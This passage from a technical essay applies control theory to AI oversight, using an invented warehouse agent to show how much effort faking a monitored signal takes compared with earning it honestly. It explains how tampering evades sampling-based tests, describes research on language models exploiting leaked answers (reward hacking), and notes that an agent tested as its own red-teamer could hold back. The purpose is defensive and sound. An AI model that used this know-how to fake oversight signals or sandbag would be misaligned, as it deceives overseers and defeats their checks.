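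The conclusion that some faking always remains depends on small amounts of tampering taking little energy, which seems plausible for many signals but not for all of them. If energy were proportional to effort instead of to its square, a part would take 2 units, one box 1 and ten boxes 10. The agent would then fake the camera's reading entirely and earn the scale's entirely, so making faking harder than honest work would stop it. A fixed energy requirement would also limit faking. If the agent had to spend an energy of 1 before placing any boxes, tampering with the scale would save energy overall only when the overseer wanted a reading above about 5, and tampering with the camera only above about 1.1.

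The formula for outputs also handles an overseer who reads both instruments. For the camera and the scale together,

CWC′ = [5, 1.4; 1.4, 1.04]

with a semicolon between the rows. Making both read 1 costs exactly 1.0, the full price of an honest part. Empty boxes cannot save the agent anything because the pair passes the rank test. Now let the agent put sand in the boxes as well, with one unit of effort adding as much weight as one part. Faking both readings takes one box and 0.9 of a part's weight of sand, for (1 + 0.81) / 4 = 0.45. K is then 0.45, and the agent earns only 31% of what the overseer sees.

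### Few inputs, many nodes

The warehouse agent acts directly on the parts and the boxes, but an agent can often reach a signal only indirectly, such as through a database that feeds a report that somebody summarises for the overseer. Network scientists have worked out how energy grows in such systems, mostly for simulated networks that obey linear equations.

In *Controlling complex networks*, Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012) show that the least energy needed for a movement of size 1 lies between one divided by the Gramian's largest eigenvalue, for the easiest direction, and one divided by its smallest, for the hardest. In the warehouse, leaving out the temperature, these bounds are 0.25 (boxes) and 1 (parts). When the controller drives only one node of a larger network, the bounds can differ enormously because it influences the other nodes indirectly. In one simulated network of 20 nodes,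 with little time available, the upper bound fell with about the 36th power of the time allowed. Halving the time would therefore multiply the worst-case energy by nearly 70 billion.

The energy needed to steer in the easiest direction is less sensitive to time. Over long periods, it depends on how disturbances behave without intervention. For a system that starts at rest, Yan and colleagues find that the lower bound on this energy levels off at a fixed amount if every disturbance fades. If some disturbance neither fades nor grows, the bound keeps falling in proportion to 1/time.

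The vault with the single display has one of each, since security lapses by half every hour but an error in the display persists. Calculating the prices for different lengths of time gives

| Hours available | Earning price | Faking price | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Most of the effect of the agent's guarding wears off by the end of the day, but the agent can spread its work on the display over all 24 hours. An overseer who calculated K for a single hour would conclude that faking takes four times as much effort as guarding, and be badly wrong about an agent that can start preparing in the morning. In the warehouse, the effort needed for faking and for guarding falls together over time because parts and boxes last equally well, so K stays the same.

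The energy needed also depends on how many nodes the controller drives. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, in networks where disturbances fade and every influence is equally strong in both directions, the worst-case energy grows at least exponentially with the ratio of total nodes to driven nodes. In a network of 100 nodes where the most persistent disturbance keeps 80% of its size at each step, their bound puts the worst-case energy above 2 if the controller drives 20 nodes, above 1,700 if it drives five and above a billion if it drives two.

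*The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) reports a similar problem with the structural methods that find the smallest set of nodes a controller must drive. Driving only those nodes can take so much energy that control is impossible in practice, and the energy grows exponentially with the length of the longest chains along which control has to travel. The paper's remedy is to add inputs partway along the chains. In the ten-node chain that halves its input at every link, one more input at the sixth node cuts the energy needed at the far end from 262,144 to about 256. The same effect is a danger for an overseer. If a signal takes a lot of energy to fake only because it is far from anything the agent can touch, a single new point of access may remove most of the protection.

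These exponential energy requirements are for putting every node into a chosen state. An agent that wants to look good has a much smaller job, so the size and complexity of a system protect its overseer less than those requirements suggest. Klickstein and colleagues kept the inputs fixed and reduced the number of nodes whose final values mattered. In their three-node example, setting all three nodes took an energy of 382, and setting just one took 66.3. In larger simulated networks, where the controller drove about half the nodes, the worst-case energy fell exponentially as they removed targets. They found the same pattern in data on food webs, metabolic networks and social networks. The reduction was greatest in sparse networks with a few highly connected hubs, which also take the most energy to control completely.

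An overseer with few signals is therefore in a weak position, because the agent only has to reproduce the handful of numbers the overseer sees, not everything that honest work would have left behind. The rest of the system can end up in any state. The complexity of a company's computer systems doesn't show that an agent couldn't fake the monthly report on them.

Adding a signal can raise the faking price and never lowers it, because any plan that fakes the longer list of readings also fakes the shorter one. Honest work usually produces the extra reading anyway. But the increase in the faking price may be far from exponential. In the warehouse with sand, adding the scale to the camera raises the price from 0.25 to 0.45, less than double. The steep increases in the network results come from having to move many things through few inputs. An agent with a separate way into each sensor doesn't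 have that problem, so the prices of faking each sensor roughly add up.

The scaling laws also don't give the energy needed for any particular system. *Energy Scaling with Control Distance in Complex Networks* (2018) predicts energy more accurately by accounting for how far the targets are from the driven nodes. A follow-up, *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (2018), finds that when the driven and target nodes are chosen at random, the few most distant targets account for most of the energy. The number of these distant targets varies so much that the average is a poor guide to any single case. An overseer therefore has to calculate the energy for the system at hand. In a large network this needs care, because ordinary computer arithmetic can fail when a Gramian has very small eigenvalues. Klickstein and colleagues used software that kept errors below one part in 10¹⁰⁰.

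### Influence in bits

The energy needed to change a reading doesn't reflect how noisy the sensor is. Raising the camera's count by a hundredth of a part takes almost no energy, but if its readings vary by a tenth of a part, the change makes no practical difference to what the overseer sees. Empowerment, a measure from information theory, includes the noise. It describes how far an agent's actions can influence what a sensor later shows, and is defined exactly as a channel capacity, the most information, in bits, that the agent could send to the sensor through its choice of actions.

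Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, calculate this capacity for linear systems with noisy sensors. They limit the total power of the control signal, because with unlimited power the capacity would be infinite. For a single sensor and a fixed number of steps, the standard formula for a channel with Gaussian noise gives

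capacity = ½ log₂(1 + Pg/σ²)

where P is the limit on the average energy of the agent's plans, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and g is the sensor's entry in CWC′, calculated for whichever inputs we want to study.

For the warehouse over four hours, with P = 1 and σ = 0.1, the tampering input alone gives a g of 4 on the camera and 0.04 on the scale.

| Inputs in use | Capacity over the camera (bits) | Capacity over the scale (bits) |
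|---|---|---|
| Storing parts | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Empty boxes | 4.32 | 1.16 |
| Both | 4.48 | 3.36 |

With 4.32 bits, the agent could use boxes to produce about 20 camera readings that the overseer could reliably tell apart. With 1.16 bits, it could produce just over two on the scale. The values in the rows are not additive, because both inputs draw on the same energy and move the same reading.

The bottom row also shows how total capacity can mislead. The camera has the higher total capacity because it responds more strongly to the agent, but much of that response is to boxes, so an overseer who picked the signal with the highest capacity would pick the wrong one. Capacity is useful for oversight only if we calculate it separately for tampering and for honest work.

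With several outputs, the agent has to decide how to divide its power. Tiomkin and colleagues show that it can do this optimally by splitting the Gramian into its eigenvectors and applying a rule called water-filling. The rule gives the most power to directions where the agent's influence is strong relative to the noise, and none to directions where it is too weak to justify using any.

They also find that in a stable system with a perfect sensor but random disturbances, the agent's capacity approaches a finite limit as it gets more time, because the effects of its earlier actions fade. This limit doesn't apply to the warehouse, where boxes stay on the shelves and no random disturbance builds up alongside them, so over 40 hours the same total energy would give the agent 5.98 bits over the camera.

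Two papers from 2026 extend the measure in ways that matter for overseers. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) covers several agents acting on one system. Each agent has its own sensor, which defines the parts of the future that agent wants to influence, and the other agents' actions count as noise. Shah and colleagues then look for an equilibrium in which no agent can gain influence by changing its own probing. In a simulation with two mechanically linked agents, one came to dominate when their strengths differed, and the two cooperated when their strengths were similar.

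An overseer could limit tampering by letting a second agent jostle the sensor, but this would also hide the results of honest work. In the warehouse, suppose that the second agent's interference raises the camera's noise to a standard deviation of 1. The first agent's capacity to tamper falls from 4.32 bits to 1.16, but its capacity through honest work falls from 3.33 bits to 0.5, so the overseer loses most of the useful information. K doesn't change, because neither of the quantities used to calculate it includes noise.

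*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different limitation. For nonlinear systems, the usual method measures an agent's influence by approximating the dynamics around a path on which the agent does nothing, then considering small actions around that path. The paper instead approximates the dynamics around the actions the agent plans to take, which are chosen to increase its influence. In one simulation, a fallen one-legged hopping robot gets into a crouch, from which it has more control, without being given the goal of standing up. The usual method fails to produce this behavior. An overseer who measures an agent's influence from its idle position could similarly underestimate that influence, because the agent may have little influence over a log now but a great deal after obtaining a password.

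### What energy means for a software agent

For robots that carry boxes, energy resembles something physical. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* also uses "energy" for the effort needed to control a biological or social system, such as the effort of changing a few people's opinions to steer a social network. Energy has no obvious equivalent for a software agent. It might stand for computing power, the number of steps the agent takes, the performance it gives up on its real task, or the risk that somebody catches it.

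None of these is naturally a sum of squares. Computing power and steps are often closer to proportional, which would lead the agent to use only the route that needs less of them. Editing a file so that it reads 1,000 is no harder than editing it so that it reads 1, so nearly all of that cost is one-off. Lost performance fits the squared form better, because if the agent neglects its least valuable work first, each further hour of tampering reduces performance more than the last. Risk depends on how the overseer checks, and it may jump when a reading starts to look strange. The formula K/(1+K) is best treated as a rough model of cases in which costs climb steadily, not as a forecast of how much a given agent will cheat.

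Researchers have some evidence that effort is a meaningful quantity for language models. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems where the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. They then cut off a model's written reasoning at various points, forced it to answer immediately and recorded the average reward. A model that relied on the leaked answer could get the reward after a small fraction of its reasoning, while a model that solved the problem needed nearly all of it. In one test, using this difference to identify hacked answers gave an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, and is at most 1) close to 1.0. The score for a second language model that read the full reasoning for signs of cheating levelled off near 0.7.

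The length of the reasoning would have been a bad measure of effort, because the models that cheated still wrote out plausible solutions, and word counts would have been nearly the same for cheating and for doing the task. The better measure expresses effort as a fraction of what the model wrote, which makes it hard to compare across models. It also needs reasoning to cut off, and in one of the coding experiments the smallest model learned to skip the reasoning altogether. Wang and colleagues also assume that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than doing the task, which means a K below 1. We can't tell from their results how often that assumption holds outside environments with a planted loophole.

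A penalty used in training may also make a reading harder to fake. Developers who train a model on a learned reward often penalize it for moving too far from the original model, measured by the KL divergence between the two models' outputs. They hope that exploiting errors in the reward will move the model so far that the penalty outweighs the gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this depends on how common very large errors are. If they are rare enough (the error is "light-tailed"), relaxing the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful. If they are more common (the error is "heavy-tailed"), some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

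Their result exposes an assumption in the warehouse example, where the effort of faking a reading and the effort of earning it both grow with the square of the reading, so K is the same for a reading of 1 as for a reading of 100. Suppose that faking a reading of r on the scale took 25r units of effort, while earning it still took r². Faking would then take 25 times as much effort as honest work at a reading of 1, the same amount at 25, and a quarter as much at 100. Such a signal would look safe in tests with modest targets but fail when the overseer asked for outstanding results.

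The comparison also depends on the choice of units. Pasqualetti and colleagues assume that one unit of input has the same direct effect at every node the controller drives. This is convenient for comparing networks, but it doesn't establish that a unit of storing and a unit of tampering are equally burdensome. Let ρ be the weight on tampering, so that the agent's cost is the sum of u₁² + ρu₂² over the four hours. The warehouse equations don't determine ρ, yet both readings depend on it, since the camera's K is 0.25ρ and the scale's is 25ρ. At ρ = 4, tampering with the camera looks as costly as storing, and at ρ = 100 the camera looks as safe as the scale does at ρ = 1.

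Some conclusions hold whatever ρ is. The scale's K is 100 times the camera's, because the agent tampers with both by the same means and a box moves the camera's reading ten times as far. Changing the units of the reading, for example by counting parts in dozens, does not affect K, because the earning price and the faking price change in the same proportion. An overseer can therefore be fairly confident about which of two signals is harder to fake by a given method, but much less confident about how much faking to expect from either. Comparing different methods, such as boxes and bribery, requires choosing and defending a common measure of cost.

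Faking a reading also takes less energy as agents become more capable. If the warehouse agent becomes ten times as effective at everything, the energy needed to produce any given reading, honestly or by tampering, falls by a factor of 100. K stays the same, but with an energy of 1 the agent can now fake a reading of 2 on the scale, up from 0.2. If only its skill at tampering improves, K falls too. A fivefold improvement lowers the scale's K from 25 to 1, and a tenfold improvement lowers it to 0.25, the camera's original K. There is no general reason to expect an agent's honest and dishonest skills to improve at the same rate.

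*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures how the influence of language-model agents changes with their abilities. It defines empowerment as the number of bits that an agent's actual actions convey about later states, which can be much less than the agent's capacity if it doesn't use all its options. Empowerment mostly rose with capability. In simulated airline customer-service tasks, it was 0.59 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 32 billion. It also varied with access. In a web-browsing test where agents had to find a hidden username and password, actions that entered valid credentials averaged 0.268 bits, while invalid attempts averaged slightly below zero (the estimate is approximate and can go negative). GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, logged in on 137 of 182 tasks when it could remember one previous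 step, and failed when it had no memory.

The exceptions show why such numbers should not be read as a measure of the danger to any particular signal. In the retail version of the customer-service tasks, where all the models nearly always failed, the smaller ones scored higher because they made up varied invalid commands and got varied error messages back. In another test, a model's score was inflated because in 40% of its runs it left the test site for the real internet. That is certainly influence, but it is little evidence of whether the model could steer a given log or rating toward a chosen result. To find that out, the overseer would have to measure the agent's influence on that log or rating specifically, and separate the part that comes from changing the outcome from the part that does not.

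## Estimating reach from data when the equations are unknown

The rank test and the Gramian both need the matrices A, B and C, and nobody can write those down for an agent that works through a company's email and databases. But an overseer can often run the system many times and record what happens. The overseer can use the records to see which readings occur and which parts of the world respond to the agent's actions. The overseer can also use them to train a model of the world, then search that model for the worst the agent could do.

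### Sampling the readings

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) works out how many runs it takes to estimate a reachable set. The paper studies how well people can control a generative model by prompting it. The prompts are the inputs, the model's replies are the state, and a scoring program turns each reply into an output, such as a rating from 0 to 1 for formality. The method treats everything between input and output as a black box.

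An analyst first fixes a starting state, a length of time and a probability distribution for drawing the inputs. The analyst then divides the range of the output into N bins and chooses two small numbers. A bin counts as reachable only if a random run lands in it with probability at least p, and δ is the acceptable chance of overlooking a bin that counts. The last step is to run the system m times with random inputs and list the bins that turned up, where

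m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

The proof starts with a single bin that counts. One run misses it with probability at most 1 − p, so all m runs miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the probability of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives the second term. The first term is needed because m runs can land in at most m bins.

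With 20 bins, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the formula gives 597 runs. Lowering p to 0.001 raises this to about 6,000, because the number of runs grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. Increasing the confidence adds far fewer runs. Cutting δ to 0.005 while keeping p at 0.01 raises the total only to 826.

Cheng and colleagues checked the formula on Gemma3-4B, a small language model, using 10,000 scored replies as a stand-in for the truth. The formula prescribed 104 runs, but about 40 would have been enough. The paper's worked example on toxic text needs recalculating, though. For eight bins, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.001, the paper gives 2,204 runs, but the formula gives 5,073. The smaller number seems to come from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms. With 2,204 runs, the formula can only limit the chance of overlooking a bin to 88%, not the intended 5%.

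A single starting state may be unusual, so a second bound covers many of them. Suppose that we want the readings that at least a share 1 − α of starting states can reach. The analyst samples k starting states, estimates the reachable set of each, and keeps only the bins that appear in every estimate. The bound is

k ≥ log(εδ) / log(1 − α)

where ε is the tolerated error in the final set and δ is the tolerated chance of exceeding it. With α = 0.1 and both of the others at 0.05, this gives 57 starting states. It assumes that all 57 estimates are right, and their errors compound. If each has a 5% chance of missing something, the chance that none does may be as low as 5%. Reducing the risk to 0.1% for each starting state takes 986 runs apiece (with 20 bins and p = 0.01), or 56,202 in total, for an overall confidence of about 90%.

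In the main experiment, a prompt asked a language model for a story with a randomly chosen formality. If the story missed the target, the next message gave the model its score and asked it to try again, for up to five turns. When the first prompt contained no examples, none of the three small models was fully controllable. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B wasn't. The feedback often failed to bring a model to its target. When asked for a formality of 96.31%, Qwen3-4B scored 99.72%, and its next three attempts, which mostly changed only the last word or two, all scored above 99.6%. Larger models did better, but without examples even a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed its target by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

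Image models had similar trouble with counting. Cheng and colleagues asked them for 0 to 20 objects, across 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by 3.52 objects, although the correlation between its counts and the numbers requested was above 0.9.

In a test of colour saturation, by contrast, two image models reached the whole range of saturation, but the prompt gave almost no control over the result. The correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. An agent with so little control over a signal could disturb it but not steer it, unless it could try many inputs and remember which ones worked.

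### Putting the agent in the user's place

When we apply this to oversight, the agent supplies the inputs, the system is everything between its actions and the overseer's screen, and the readout is the oversight signal. The proof doesn't depend on who supplies the inputs, so the same number of runs is enough. But the runs have to be independent, and boxes left on the shelves by one run would affect the next. In practice, the overseer needs a simulator or a spare copy of the system that it can reset before each run.

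Sampling only the signal shows which values the agent can reach, but not whether it reaches them honestly or by tampering. To isolate tampering, the overseer can hold the outcome fixed during the test. In the invented warehouse, the overseer could lock the loading door so that no parts come in, and any rise in the camera's count would then be fake. If the outcome can't be held fixed, the overseer has to measure it independently in every run and group the runs by both signal and outcome. Twenty bins for the camera's count and twenty for the actual stock make 400 pairs, and covering them all would take about 3,600 runs even if every pair were equally likely.

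Suppose the overseer locks the door and, in each of four hours, a test program shelves a random number of empty boxes from 0 to 5. The camera can then show anything up to 20. With 20 bins and p = 0.01, the overseer makes 597 runs. The guarantee covers readings from 3 to 17, which each turn up in more than 1% of runs. A reading of 20 requires five boxes in every hour, which happens in only one run out of 1,296 on average, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, and there is a 63% chance that it never appears in the 597 runs.

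If the overseer records the energy of each run, the same runs can also give a rough estimate of the least energy needed to produce a reading. The lowest-energy run that produced the reading sets an upper limit. A reading of 4 takes 4 units of energy if the agent shelves one box an hour. Most samples of 597 runs would miss that exact sequence and give an estimate of 6, from runs that shelve two boxes in one hour and one box in each of two others. Sampling can only overestimate the minimum, which is dangerous when the agent is faking, because faking then looks harder than it is. Sampling can also overestimate the least energy needed to earn the reading, so an estimate of K could be too high or too low.

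Changing roles also changes which starting states matter. A person who wants a reliable model cares about readings that nearly every starting state can reach, so Cheng and colleagues keep only the bins that all the estimates share. An overseer should also worry about a reading that the agent can fake from only a few starting states, such as when the night staff have gone home, and keeping only the shared bins would discard that reading. The overseer can instead draw a new starting state at random for every run and use the first bound, which then covers every reading with an overall probability of at least p. If the agent can fake a reading on only 5% of nights, and random actions succeed on one in ten of those nights, the overall probability is 0.5%, so p must be 0.5% or less to cover that reading.

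A test program that draws its inputs from a list of known tricks can find only those tricks and their combinations. One that draws from everything the agent could physically do, such as every command its account accepts, might find a route nobody listed, though most of its runs would be nonsense.

### Learning which parts of the world respond

Sampling requires choosing the signal in advance. Other methods start from raw observations, such as video, and learn which parts depend on the agent's actions. Researchers mostly develop these methods to help agents plan by ignoring what they can't affect. An overseer could use the same split to identify which signals an agent can affect and which are exogenous.

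Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, introduced an early method of this kind, called AC-State. It trains an encoder f, a network that turns each observation o into one of a limited number of codes. A second network sees the codes for two observations, k steps apart, and has to guess the first action the agent took between them. Training minimises

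−log P(u(t) | f(o(t)), f(o(t+k)), k)

averaged over many moments and many values of k, while using as few codes as possible. Information about the weather doesn't help to guess the action, so the pressure to use few codes removes it. Information about where the agent's actions led does help, so it stays.

The guarantee requires the part of the world that the agent controls to have a finite number of states and to change deterministically. The agent must be able to get from any of these states to any other, and each observation must identify the state. While researchers collect the data, the agent must also try every action in every state without reacting to anything exogenous.

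In one experiment, a robot arm moved between nine positions in front of a television, colour-changing lights and people walking about. After six hours and 14,000 samples, AC-State had learned the arm's position. When Lamb and colleagues trained another network to redraw the scene from AC-State's codes, it put the arm in the right place and left the television and lights blank. A version of AC-State that looked only one step ahead confused three distant positions. In another experiment, nine agents moved through nine separate mazes on one screen. With 3,000 samples, AC-State almost perfectly tracked the agent whose actions it was given and ignored the other eight.

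In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found two flaws in the guarantee. One is in Lamb and colleagues' claim that the method only needs to look D steps ahead, where D is the most steps the agent needs to get from any state to any other. They give an example with four states and D = 3 in which the agent can choose between two of the states, but only by acting four steps earlier. Because AC-State looks only three steps ahead, it gives both states the same code. They prove that looking 2D² + D steps ahead avoids this problem. That is 21 steps in the example and 210 when D = 10.

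The other flaw arises in periodic systems, which can return to a state only after a multiple of some fixed number of steps. Two states may then never be reachable from a common starting point in the same number of steps, and AC-State can give them the same code however far ahead it looks. Levine and colleagues' fix, ACDF, adds the task of predicting the next code from the current code and the action. If two states share a code but lead to different places, the prediction fails and training has to separate them. On a periodic maze, ACDF learned a usable encoder in 19 of 20 training runs, and AC-State in one. Both succeeded in all 20 runs on the original maze.

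These failures matter for an overseer, even though Levine and colleagues describe them as edge cases, since AC-State should work if the agent can stay put in even one state. When the encoder merges two states that the agent can choose between, the analysis misses part of the agent's influence, and a signal that depends on the difference between those states looks safer than it is.

The assumptions about data collection are also hard to meet with a working agent. If the warehouse agent stores more parts on warm days, the temperature helps to predict its actions, so the encoder may keep the temperature even though the agent can't change it. That error is minor, but a more serious one occurs if the agent never puts up empty boxes during data collection, because the records then contain no sign that it could. Tampering that can't be undone, such as deleting a log, breaks the assumption that the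 agent can return to any state.

AC-State also puts everything that responds to the agent into one code. That code would include both parts and boxes, so it could separate the camera from the thermometer but not honest work from tampering. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2026) looks for separate variables that the agent can control independently. Its example is a lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. Comparing what happens after flipping one switch with what happens after doing nothing shows which property that switch controls.

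Their method, Action-Controllable Factorization, does this with the ratio

log [P(o′ | o, u) / P(o′ | o, no action)]

where o′ is the next observation. If an action changes only one variable, all the others behave the same above and below the line and cancel out, so the ratio depends only on the variable that changed. The method can't compute this ratio directly from pixels. It trains classifiers to recognise which action produced each change, and builds them so that each learned variable makes a separate contribution.

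A theorem shows that this recovers the true variables if several conditions hold, although their order may differ and each variable's values may be reversibly transformed. Every variable must respond to some action in a way that differs from its natural behaviour, observations must determine the state, and each action's learned effect must fall on at most one learned variable. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues only conjecture that training satisfies the last condition.

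The scores measure how well each learned variable matched a true one, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.996 in a simple grid, 0.79 in a game with four rooms, 0.64 in one where a taxi carries passengers, and 0.49 in one with a key and a locked door. The three rival methods scored lower, but an overseer could hardly rely on a split between work and tampering that scored about 0.5. The taxi game is the closest to an oversight problem, because the passenger can move only with the taxi, and variables that move together are hard to separate.

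The method assumes that an action's effect shows up immediately. An agent that scheduled a program to edit a log at midnight would seem to have done nothing when it scheduled the program. The method also assumes that the relevant variables are visible. A box and a part look the same in the warehouse camera's pictures, so no analysis of those pictures alone will separate them. The overseer would have to include the floor scale's readings or the results of a person's inspection in the training data.

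### Working backwards from the worst case

Random runs rarely find the sequence of actions that does the most harm. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that control engineers use to keep robots and vehicles out of danger, looks for it directly. *When World Models Lie* (2026) sets out the version for discrete time. A margin function l(x) is negative in states that count as failures. The value V(x) is the lowest margin the system will ever have if it starts in state x and the controller does its best to stay safe. It satisfies

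V(x) = min{l(x), max over u of V(x′)}

where x′ is the state that follows x after action u. If V(x) is negative, failure is unavoidable from x.

An overseer has the opposite worry, that an agent doing its best to deceive will succeed. Let g(x) be positive in states where the overseer is deceived, and replace the minimum with a maximum:

V(x) = max{g(x), max over u of V(x′)}

A positive V(x) now means that some plan leads from x to a deceived overseer. In the warehouse with the locked door, the overseer counts as deceived when the camera reads 20. The calculation works backward from that reading. With one hour left, the agent must already have 15 boxes up. With two hours left it needs 10, with three it needs 5, and with four it can start from none. This takes four steps of arithmetic, and 597 random runs would probably miss the plan it finds.

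This calculation requires the equations and normally a table of V for every state. The table grows exponentially with the number of variables. On a grid with 100 values per variable, it has a million cells for three variables and a trillion for six, so exact solutions are practical only for small systems.

Recent work uses learning to handle both problems. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a world model, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how the list changes after each action. A classifier learns from labelled examples which latent states are failures. In one experiment the latent state still had 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so the method uses reinforcement learning to approximate the value function by trial and error inside the world model's predictions.

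This estimate can be wrong for several reasons. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can hallucinate in situations its training data barely covers. Nakamura, Bishop, Man and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that training only on data from a policy that tries to stay safe makes value estimates inaccurate for the actions other policies would take. An overseer who trained such a model on an honest agent's records should expect it to be least accurate about dishonest plans.

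The compression can also discard information that matters. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safety filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps, and that a certificate for the latent state doesn't automatically certify the real system. Labels are also a problem for oversight. In the robot experiments, they mark hazards visible in the images, but good tampering looks like success. If the labels come from the same camera that the agent can fool, the classifier will learn that a shelf of empty boxes is fine. So somebody has to check the shelves by hand, at least for the training data.

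### When the agent searches and the overseer samples

The main objection to estimating reach from samples is that an agent doesn't choose its actions at random. Any reading that turns up in a test is within reach, but a reading's absence shows only that it is rare for the inputs in the test. An agent trying to produce that reading will look for the rare inputs that lead to it, and a more capable agent will find more of them.

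Cheng and colleagues' results depended heavily on the inputs. They confirmed that some input could produce the formality scores they asked for, but none of the three models was fully controllable without examples in the prompt. With five examples, two of them were, although the models, the scoring program and the number of turns stayed the same. Cheng and colleagues accordingly say that their guarantees don't carry over to a different distribution of inputs. An overseer who tests with random actions and then deploys an agent that optimises has changed that distribution.

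A reading that is rare in a random test can still be easy to fake. A program typing at random would almost never produce the command that overwrites a log file, but that command might be only a few words long, and an agent could use it with very little effort. An agent may also produce a rare reading without trying to. If a reading has a 0.5% chance in each run, a test with p = 0.01 treats it as negligible, but an agent that acts like the test program and completes 10,000 tasks a month will produce it about 50 times. If the agent learns from its results, it may then start producing the reading deliberately.

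Lowering p helps up to a point. With p = 0.001 and about 6,000 runs, the warehouse test would find the reading of 20 about 99% of the time. But the chance of a particular sequence shrinks exponentially with its length. If the agent has eight hours, it shelves five boxes every hour in only one random run in 1.7 million. The overseer would need about five million runs for a 95% chance of seeing that sequence, while working backwards would take eight steps.

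Directed search works better than random inputs. The overseer uses a program, or a second AI system, that has access to the reading and tries to raise it while the outcome stays fixed. In one version of Lamb and colleagues' maze, a third of the actions sent the agent back to the start, so the chance of lasting 20 random steps without a reset was about one in 3,300. With 25,000 samples, random exploration reached no more than a quarter of the maze. An agent that used its learned codes to plan routes to places it had rarely visited reached all of it.

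A successful search proves that the reading can be faked, because it produces a plan that works. A failed search shows that this searcher did not find a plan with the time and tools it had. That is stronger evidence than a random test, but only if the searcher is at least as capable as the agent. The obvious searcher to use is the agent itself, told to fake the reading in a test copy of the system. It has the right skills, but if it held back during the test, the signal would look safer than it is.

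The overseer also has to repeat the test for each new model, since a better agent can reach readings that the last one could not. This applies even to signals that seem close to the agent's real intentions, such as the reasoning it writes down before acting, which monitors often review. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in tests before deployment, several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system seem to be weakening. Random sampling takes little enough effort to repeat for every release. A thorough directed search takes more, so an overseer with limited resources should save it for the signals that decide whether an agent keeps running.

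## Checking whether a faked reading leaves a trace

Tests before deployment will miss some of the readings that an agent can fake, so an overseer also needs a way to notice faking as it happens. An overseer who keeps a log can check whether the whole history of readings fits honest work, which is harder for a faking agent to pass than a check on the latest readings alone. Control theorists treat this as the problem of recovering a system's unknown inputs from its outputs, and they use it to detect faults and cyberattacks, where the unknown input is a leak or an intruder's actions. In oversight, the unknown inputs are the agent's actions.

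### Working back from readings to actions

A system is left-invertible if, from a known starting state, different sequences of inputs always produce different sequences of outputs. Anyone who knows the equations and watches the outputs for long enough can then work out the inputs. Research on this property dates from the 1960s, according to the survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026). The observer usually has to wait, because different inputs take time to produce distinguishable outputs. In the invented warehouse, the wait is one hour, since an action first shows up in the next reading.

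The test for left-invertibility uses the matrix

P(z) = [A − zI, B; C, 0]

where z is any number, real or complex, I is the identity matrix, and the semicolon separates the upper rows from the lower ones. With n state variables and m unknown inputs, the system is left-invertible if P(z) has rank n + m for at least one z. This is possible only if there are at least as many outputs as inputs, as Breukelman, Shinohara and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Unknown Input Reconstruction for MIMO Systems with Convergence Guarantees*, point out.

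Suppose that after four hours the camera reads 1 and the floor scale reads 0.28. Each empty box widens the gap between the two readings by 0.9, so the camera's bias is (1 − 0.28)/0.9 = 0.8, and only 0.2 of a part is on the shelves. This mixture of parts and empty boxes takes the least energy for an agent judged on the camera alone.

The hourly log shows which inputs the agent used to get there. If the camera reading rose by 0.25 every hour and the scale reading by 0.07, the gap grew by 0.18 an hour, which corresponds to 0.2 of a box. The other 0.05 of the camera's rise came from real parts. The agent's inputs were therefore u₁ = 0.1 and u₂ = 0.2 in each hour.

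The overseer can't tell what the agent did from the camera alone. A count that rises by 0.25 an hour fits an agent that stored one part, an agent that put up one box, and any mixture of the two. A longer log doesn't help, because each hour adds two unknown inputs and only one camera reading.

An overseer can sometimes use a log to detect faking that the final readings don't reveal. The stacked rank test showed that an agent with boxes and sand can fully fake both instruments, and a system with three inputs and two signals can't be left-invertible. But *Sparsity in control problems* explains that an observer can get around this limit if only a few inputs are active at any one time. If the warehouse robots could handle only parts, only boxes or only sand in any hour, each hour's changes in the two readings would show which one they had handled, even if the final readings looked honest. The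 overseer would have to enforce that restriction, because an hour in which the agent used both boxes and sand could produce the same changes as an hour of honest work.

### Which inputs no monitor can notice

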